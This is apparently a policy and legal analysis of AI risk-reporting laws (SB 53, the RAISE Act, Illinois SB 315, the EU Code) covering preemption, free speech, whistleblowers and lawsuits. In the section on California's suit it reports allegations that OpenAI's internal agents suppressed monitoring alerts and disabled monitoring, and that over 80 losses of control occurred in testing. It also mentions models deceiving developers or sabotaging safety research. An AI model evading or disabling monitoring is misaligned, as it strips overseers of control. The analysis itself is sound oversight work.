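The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would include most people who run biological tests, but perhaps not the communications officer who wrote the launch post. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees who report a breach of the law. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position because the special protection refers to employees, and the evaluators' contracts may restrict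 what they can disclose.

A gap in the reporting duty can also weaken whistleblower protection. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to name the attacker its report assumes, so a researcher who complains only about that omission may not be reporting a breach. The researcher would be safer explaining why the omission makes a statement misleading, or what danger it hides.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law for protection. In September 2026, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The EU's AI Office has its own reporting tool, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act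 since August 2026. The directive may help less here because many of the people who test the largest American models work outside the EU.

Regulators also need staff who can understand what a whistleblower sends them. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models. New York is still recruiting. Spangler reports that Marc Gilman, DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act, previously led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Large developers must pay DIGIT's costs, so it doesn't have to rely on the state's general budget for expert staff.

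James announced a separate enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. EconoTimes reports that the unit will pursue breaches of the RAISE Act while DIGIT handles registration and incident reports. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, harmful chatbot features for children and the distribution of intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Because those cases involve identifiable victims, they may well take priority over vague disclosures in system cards.

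SB 53 did not give California's Attorney General an equivalent unit, but the complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta. StateScoop also reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models. Auditors with access to a developer's files could find an omitted test without waiting for an employee to report it.

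### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring such a model to have extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, like deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

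OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It had tested for that autonomy with indirect measures, and its experts had concluded that the model didn't show it.

The dispute is about OpenAI's assumptions that both abilities had to be present before the duty applied and that its proxies would detect the second one. OpenAI had published its reasoning in the model's system card, which gave the Midas Project something specific to challenge. If OpenAI had written only that it "applied the safeguards required by our framework", an outsider would have struggled to identify the disagreement.

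OpenAI's reading may well be what it intended when it wrote the framework. But if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after building the model, the duty to follow the framework constrains it much less. A court could prevent this by reading unclear promises as the public would reasonably understand them. No court has had to decide the question, because the Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty and Bonta's later suit against OpenAI concerns different events.

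### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's title page and introduction do not mention SB 53. The state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

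One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to an SB 53 claim. If those policies were part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, violating them would also breach SB 53, and that breach could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53's definitions help explain why a general law suited the case better. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category requires harm on the scale that the statute defines as catastrophic. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but far below that scale.

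The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. Some of OpenAI's incidents might qualify. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta, agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Experts would have to judge whether that materially increased catastrophic risk.

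The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The 50 or so undisclosed incidents don't prove a breach of SB 53, because many may not be incidents as that law defines them. The state can instead argue under the Unfair Competition Law that the partial count contributed to a misleading picture of OpenAI's safety. Even if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would total only $400,000 across both defendants. Court orders could matter far more, because they might change how OpenAI tests its models.

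Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) says the complaint accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. An incomplete answer to a formal request could itself lead to a fine in the EU, whereas the usual remedy in California is to ask a judge to order a fuller answer. The lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain the files, through the pre-trial exchange of evidence.

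OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The first point is a weak answer to the deception claim, because one company's assurances can be misleading even if the whole industry shares the problem. The published reports help OpenAI more, but they came after the attack, and the state's case also concerns what the company said before it.

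The deception claim depends partly on OpenAI's failure to disclose an alleged lack of safeguards on experimental models. The nuisance claim rests on the danger to other people's computer systems, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had described its experiments fully.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups call five practices unlawful, including AI systems that improve themselves and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

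The groups seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53's rule that only the Attorney General can recover its penalty doesn't directly block them. But private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and resources to counter the practice it challenges. The groups may be able to show that, but persuading a judge to freeze an industry's research will be much harder.

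*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, quotes the companies' own warnings at length and does not centre on anything they concealed. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a statement in Anthropic's November share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

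Using candid statements as evidence could make developers' lawyers more cautious about risk reports. That caution would make most sense for broad predictions of disaster. A statement that biologists used a helpful-only version with search tools is much less useful to someone trying to freeze development. It could also help the developer show that an alarming score came from a laboratory test and not from the product on sale.

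## Could federal law or free-speech rules strike down the state duties?

Congress could replace the state duties, but it had not done so by early December 2026, and the President cannot do it alone. The First Amendment is a separate threat because its protection of free speech limits the power of any American government to make a company speak. It probably allows a duty to state that filters were off during a test. It is less likely to allow a duty to predict who will attack or to rate a risk.

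### What an executive order can do

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state rules. A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make it.

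An executive order is an instruction from the President to the federal government. Without a statute authorizing it, an order cannot cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so developers must still obey these state laws.

President Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore works indirectly. It told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, though the commission's power to impose one is doubtful because its statutes mostly concern communications networks. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December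 22, 2025* (2025) notes that the order also called for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws could be "prime targets" for a challenge. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over either, and its known activity concerns other kinds of law. In August 2026, it filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed. In November, the department announced a new AI group, separate from the litigation task force, to coordinate criminal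 and civil enforcement, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The task force has no federal statute to rely on, so it would need a constitutional argument against SB 53. Its better argument is under the First Amendment, but it could also argue that California burdens interstate commerce by regulating models sold across the country. The Supreme Court made that second argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by rejecting a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, so it lacks the favouritism that courts most readily strike down.

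A June 2026 executive order on AI security did not change the state duties. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A developer that gives officials early access must still publish any report that state law requires.

### Where SB 53 gives way

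Section 5 of California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, provides that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause adds little, because federal law would prevail anyway. The act also has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of it in force if a court strikes down one part. Together, the two clauses show that legislators wanted to preserve as much of the act as possible.

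The clause on federal contracts matters more. A duty under SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract. For example, if a developer tests its model's biological abilities for a federal laboratory under a contract that forbids it to reveal the results, SB 53 would not require it to summarise them.

This exception could let a developer withhold more than a redaction would. A developer that redacts a result for national security reasons must normally tell readers that something is missing. If the contract forbids the developer even to acknowledge the test, the exception would presumably excuse it from giving that notice too. But because of the word "strictly", a developer should not be able to rely on a contract that merely permits secrecy, and it would still have to report its other tests.

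### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, including Illinois's SB 315. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, favouring a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

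The two representatives then produced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover existing duties despite the word "new".

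The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the first of those areas to include disclosure of the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests for catastrophic risk. New York's regulator would be asking for almost exactly that if it made developers state the attacker, access conditions and safeguard status behind each result. The bill would therefore block the easiest way to strengthen the state reports. According to Trahan's office, it would preserve generally applicable laws, so a state could probably still use consumer-protection law against a misleading safety claim.

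Senators have been negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care would push a developer to consider which attackers it can foresee, but this differs from a duty to name them in a report.

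None of these proposals is law. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

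### What a federal risk report would have to state

The FRONTIER Act's list of contents for a transparency report closely follows California's. Neither list mentions the assumed attacker, the access conditions of a test, or whether safeguards were on. Under the Act, the hypothetical developer whose biologists completed 41% of the tasks with the filters off could probably still describe that result in words without mentioning the filters.

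The bill would still improve on the state laws in several ways that bear on assumptions. A developer would have to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding a feature. Switching off the filters for a large group of customers might also count. Readers would learn when attackers had gained a new route to the model, but not which route the testers had used.

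The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes assistance in developing or releasing cyber weapons, so a developer could no longer leave out help to human hackers merely because a person was directing the attack, as it can under the state definitions. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", which would cover even simple coaching that a novice couldn't get elsewhere.

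Officials would see more than they do now, because a developer that redacted its report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Neither state requires this. But the public might see less, because the bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction. A developer could use that ground to remove the sentence about its filters, though it would have to describe and justify the redaction.

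The ban on misleading statements would be narrower than California's. It would apply only to the transparency report, and only if the developer "knowingly" made an inaccurate statement or conveyed a false impression. It would not cover a half-truth in a launch post. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would apply again each day, so a faulty report left online for 30 days could cost the developer $30 million.

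Two further provisions could bring out assumptions that the report omits. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, and could require them to name an attacker for each threshold. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Its staff would have access to unredacted records, and to assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, they would almost certainly have to ask who the safeguards were meant to stop.

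### SB 53 as a national standard

Congress could instead copy SB 53 into federal law and preempt other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues against this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI accepts that SB 53 is a good first step but says it lacks four things.

The first is verification. ARI argues that unless someone checks a developer's claims, enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. The second is a minimum standard. ARI points out that a company could comply by publishing a framework that says "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The third is a way to update the law. California's legislature can amend a statute within a year or so, but Congress may take many years, so a federal law without rulemaking power could remain outdated for years.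 The fourth is an emergency power, because SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one.

These criticisms are sound, and the first three apply directly to assumptions. A federal law that copied SB 53 would let every developer describe its tests without saying whether the filters were on, and no regulator could add that requirement. ARI considered the original RAISE Act a better model because it required reasonable safeguards, but New York has since replaced that text with one much like California's.

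The FRONTIER Act addresses most of ARI's points through its audits, framework rules and emergency orders. It only partly addresses the point about updating, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. This would make it easier to remove developers from the law's coverage than to add them.

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that AI development and its risks cross state lines. The White House's legislative framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A model released in San Francisco is available in Albany the same day, and the harm from a biological attack would spread beyond one state. Fifty sets of reporting rules could cost developers a great deal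 without giving readers much more information. Some safety campaigners also want a national law. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now credited the FRONTIER Act's sponsors with incorporating extensive feedback and said that federal standards should ideally have passed a year earlier.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is currently weak for risk reports, since a single document can meet California's and New York's nearly identical requirements. It would become stronger if New York and Illinois required different statements of assumptions. A federal rule requiring the same statement everywhere would be better than either situation, but one that required no statement and barred states from requiring their own would be worse than the present arrangement.

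### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts review a law that compels speech more or less strictly depending on the content of the speech and whether it is commercial.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. Under the test, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a commercial service if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied the test to aims other than preventing deception.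 In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let the city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radio-frequency exposure.

The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to display a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

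Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 involve laws that are more like risk-report requirements. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California argued that the companies only had to describe their own policies. The court held that the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contentious subjects and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test, and the court found that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment.

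In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a law requiring online businesses to assess in written reports whether their services could expose children to harmful content. It found this requirement probably unconstitutional too, because it made businesses give opinions about potential harm. The businesses had to supply the reports only to the Attorney General, on request, so a duty to give opinions may be unconstitutional even if the opinions stay confidential.

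### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in a pending case. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, a few days before the law took effect, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague, and takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation.

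In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling is encouraging for California, but it does not decide whether the law is valid. It also concerns an easier kind of disclosure, because whether a dataset contains copyrighted books is a fact about what the developer used, while a risk report must also address what might happen.

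Congress could end the dispute before the courts do. Trahan's office told Roll Call that the June draft would preempt AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act probably would not preempt it, except perhaps where a training disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

### Which assumptions could a state require?

A state could add several kinds of statement about assumptions to its transparency report requirements, and a court might treat them differently.

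| Required statement | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "The filters were off during this test" | A fact about a past test |
| "Trained biologists completed 41% of the tasks" | A fact, though people may dispute what it shows |
| "We assumed an attacker with no laboratory training" | A fact about the developer's method |
| "The likeliest attackers are small groups of science graduates" | A prediction |
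| "The remaining risk is moderate" | A judgement |

Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring developers to report what they did instead of making a forecast, which is the difference between the third and fourth rows. A developer told to "describe the attackers likely to misuse your model" has to predict who they will be. If the law instead says "state which attacker, if any, you assumed in each assessment", the developer can truthfully answer "none", and readers still get most of what they need.

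A developer's best argument is that this distinction is too simple. The developer chose which attacker to assume based on its beliefs about danger, so making it publish the choice reveals those beliefs, just as X Corp.'s definitions would have revealed its views on hate speech. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is itself fiercely disputed in politics. A risk report doesn't offer anything for sale, so a court might not treat it as commercial speech. Much of the harm developers must assess comes from a model's words, which makes the duty similar to the one in *NetChoice*.

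California's best reply is that a risk report describes the safety of a product on the market, much as a crash-test result does. People who disagree about whether AI poses an extinction risk can still agree on whether a filter was running on a particular day. Readers also need that fact to avoid being misled by a reassuring score, and preventing deception is the purpose *Zauderer* recognised. The state could add that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, requires it to summarise only the assessments conducted under that framework, and doesn't prescribe a conclusion. This freedom, which ARI sees as the law's weakness, therefore helps somewhat in defending it.

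The state has the better case for requiring developers to disclose safeguard status, access conditions and scores. Requiring them to disclose what attacker they assumed is a closer call, but that duty should probably survive if it is limited to the developer's own method. A compulsory risk rating is the most vulnerable to challenge, along with the existing summary requirements where they make a developer report its verdict. *X Corp.* shows that letting a company choose its own opinion doesn't settle whether the state can make the company publish it.

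If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling interest, and few interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. The parties would then argue over whether the state could achieve its aim with less compelled speech, for instance by collecting the same facts confidentially. California would answer that outside researchers can catch a badly designed test only if they know how the developer ran it.

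A defeat for California's law would not automatically undo New York's, because Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York. Those courts follow the Second Circuit, which applied *Zauderer* in 2009 when it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. A Supreme Court ruling would bind both states, and the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would also have to satisfy it.

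## Can one report satisfy all three sets of rules?

One report can satisfy the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The developer would have to follow the Code's list of contents, add a few basic facts that only the state laws require, and put some material in a confidential annex. But nearly everything in the report about attackers, access and safeguards would be there because of the Code. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could leave most of it out and still comply with both state laws.

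### The three assumptions side by side

In this table, "express" means a clause directly requires disclosure of the assumption. "Inferred" means a reader has to derive the duty from several clauses or general wording. "Absent" means the clause where a reader would expect the duty doesn't contain it.

| Assumption | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Inferred for misuse: 7.3(1)(c) with 2.2 and Appendix 3.2. Express for theft: 6.1 and 7.3(3) | Absent: 22757.12(c)(2) | Inferred for misuse, in the framework only: 1421(1). Absent from the report: 1421(3) |
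| Access conditions | Express: 7.1(1), 7.1(3), 7.3(1)(b) and (e) | Absent: 22757.12(c) | Absent: 1421(3) |
| Safeguard status | Express: 7.3(1)(d) and (e) | Absent for each test, inferred for the released model: 22757.12(c)(2) | Absent for each test, inferred for the released model: 1421(3) |

The two states differ only on the attacker, because New York wants the thresholds in the framework described "in detail".

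### Why the same sentence can mean different things

A developer might write "We judge the remaining risk to be low" in a report meant for all three audiences. The meaning of that sentence depends on which models the rules cover, what counts as risk under them, when the developer wrote it and how much evidence must accompany it.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whereas the state laws start at 10^26. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to submit a full assessment to the AI Office but nothing to California. The lack of a transparency report for such a model doesn't mean that nobody thought it dangerous.

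The EU threshold may also change. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the Code's chairs, who said they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

The definitions of risk differ more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers chemical and biological accidents as well as attacks, and it includes large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. The state definition leaves out such manipulation and most hacking that a person directs. A developer could therefore truthfully tell California that the "catastrophic risk" is low and tell the AI Office that the systemic risk from cyberattacks is high.

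SB 53's definition is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it can cover help that older, downloadable models already give. EU law treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a developer might argue that such help doesn't count. That argument is weak for biological weapons, which the Code requires every signatory to assess. It would fail under SB 53, which excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A common report should either state which definition each verdict uses or apply the broader test on each point.

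The copies of the report would diverge after launch because the Code requires updates in cases where the two states don't. Suppose someone publishes a reliable way past the model's filters two months after launch. If this undermines the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk, the signatory must update its Model Report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Neither state requires a new transparency report, because the developer hasn't released or modified anything. The Code's other examples of reasons to update include a near miss involving a similar model and a marked advance in testing methods, so after a year the AI Office could have a fourth version of the report while the public still has the first.

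The Code requires each update to have a version number, a date and a list of changes. Printing the version number on the public edition would take little effort and would at least show readers when their edition is out of date.

Deadlines at launch also differ. The Code can allow a delay for the full Model Report, but the states allow none, so the public edition may have to come out before the Code's version, even though that version contains the supporting evidence.

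As for detail, the Code asks for all relevant test results, while the states ask only for summaries, and only from large developers.

### A single report on the sample claim

For the hypothetical developer, whose scores were 8% for novices and 41% for biologists, a report that met all three sets of rules might have this outline.

| Part | What it would state | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic facts | Website, contact, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions | The states; the Code asks only about some of these |
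| 2. Verdict | "With filters on, the app gives no meaningful help to people without laboratory training. We accept the risk from biologists because they would first have to defeat the filters or steal the weights." | All three; the reasons only under the Code |
| 3. Attackers | Novices and trained biologists acting alone, and the thieves the company defends against | The Code, partly by inference |
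| 4. Tests | Both scores, who took part, the model version, tools, filters, scoring and any human baseline | All three in summary; the scores and conditions only under the Code |
| 5. Risk with and without safeguards | "Low with them, high without them" | The Code |
| 6. Safeguards | Filters and refusals, with their known weaknesses | The states in summary; the weaknesses only under the Code |
| 7. Outside evaluators | Who tested the model, for how long and with which version | All three; the time and access only under the Code |
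| 8. When the verdict fails | "If a reliable jailbreak spreads or the weights leak" | The Code |
| 9. Confidential annex | Ten random test samples, security measures, plans for the next six months | The Code |

Without the Code, the report would omit parts 3, 5, 8 and 9. Part 4 could be a single sentence stating that the developer ran both tests and the model stayed below its threshold. The verdict could again be "no meaningful help with biological weapons", subject to the ban on misleading statements.

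A Model Report alone wouldn't satisfy either state's law, though the gaps would be small. The Code's safety chapter doesn't require a release date or a list of supported languages. A developer could describe every biological test in full and still breach SB 53 by omitting a language the model supports.

The annex exists because some of the material the Code requires shouldn't be public. For example, five randomly chosen answers from the biologists' test might include usable instructions. If the developer published its whole Model Report with those passages blacked out, the state rules would require it to describe and justify the redactions. If it instead sent the passages to the AI Office in a separate annex, those rules wouldn't apply, because it wouldn't be publishing the annex to comply with state law. Using an annex is easier for the developer, but the public learns less and may never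 know that the annex exists.

### One document, but no set format

Both state laws let a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. The developer can therefore publish one card for both states and use much of its text in the Model Report. Under the Code, a signatory may refer the AI Office to reports it has already supplied, and may cover several models in one Model Report if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

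Using one report saves work, but none of the three instruments prescribes headings, an order or a standard way to label a test. One developer might state its safeguard status beside every score, another in a footnote to an appendix, and a third only in a general remark about its methods. All three reports could meet the legal requirements, but a reader would still have to search each one to find out whether the scores are comparable.

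### What Illinois adds

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need an Illinois framework or an audit until 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, but its reporting requirements are hardly more specific than California's. It repeats California's seven basic items and four summaries, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the same dangers. Its framework clause requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, but omits New York's phrase "in detail". Illinois would have the same entries as California in the comparison table. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model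 emerging. That is right about the headings of the reports, but not about how much developers must write under them.

Large developers must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act doesn't specify any data fields, so a developer could supply a file containing only the sentence "The model did not reach our threshold", from which a computer could extract no more information than a human reader could. The requirement would be much more useful if every file had one field for the attacker and another for the safeguards.

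During 2027, large developers must summarise assessments they conducted under their frameworks, even though Illinois won't yet require them to have a framework. A developer might argue that it has nothing to summarise until 2028, but that argument is weak for any company that already has a Californian framework, because Illinois's definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

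The audit requirement matters more. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10, which contains the framework and reporting duties. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

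The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. That limits what the audits can check. If the framework provides only for tests on novices, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them, but nothing in the Act requires anyone to consider whether the developer should have tested biologists too.

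But section 10 also bans materially misleading statements. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section would have to compare the claim of "no meaningful help with biological weapons" with the developer's files, which would include the 41% result. If the auditor thought the claim misleading, the published report would have to describe and explain the deviation. This would be the first routine check in any of the three states on whether a public risk claim fits its evidence.

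How well it works will depend on the auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Developers may also restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. An auditor with two days to do this might only check that each document exists.

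Signing the Code won't meet Illinois's requirements. The Act lets the state's emergency management agency accept compliance with an equivalent law instead, but only a federal law that requires independent audits. Under a separate bill put before the Illinois General Assembly, being bound by the EU's safety and security requirements could count towards compliance, but SB 315 has no such clause. In New York, a bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) proposed third-party verification of developers' compliance, after the legislature had dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

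### Standards that do ask for test conditions

The most specific requirements are in documents that no developer has to follow. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most useful of these for the three assumptions. A report that earns full credit under STREAM states the type of attacker, the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. It also gives limits on computing time and describes how hard the testers tried to get round the safeguards.

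STREAM is weaker on how the attacker gets access to the model. A developer can describe the tools and the model version without stating whether it assumed the attacker was a subscriber, an insider or someone who stole the model.

Its requirement on alternative conditions addresses a problem that none of the laws solves. A developer must either report results under safety-relevant variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it didn't run such tests. A company that had tested only with filters on would have to disclose that. Reports must also label each result with the version tested, which Anthropic's September system card didn't do for every score.

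The standard's first version covers benchmarks, in which the model itself answers a fixed set of questions. But the sample claim rests on tests in which people use the model to complete tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for those. A developer could use the standard's fields for attacker, version and safeguards, but it would also need to describe its participants and what they could do without the model. Outsiders can already use the standard to grade reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports that developers had published before the standard existed.

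The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, has published guidance on biological tests, capability thresholds and what is too dangerous to publish. The guidance covers the attacker and the safeguards mainly as part of designing a good test. It is advice among developers and does not list what they must tell readers.

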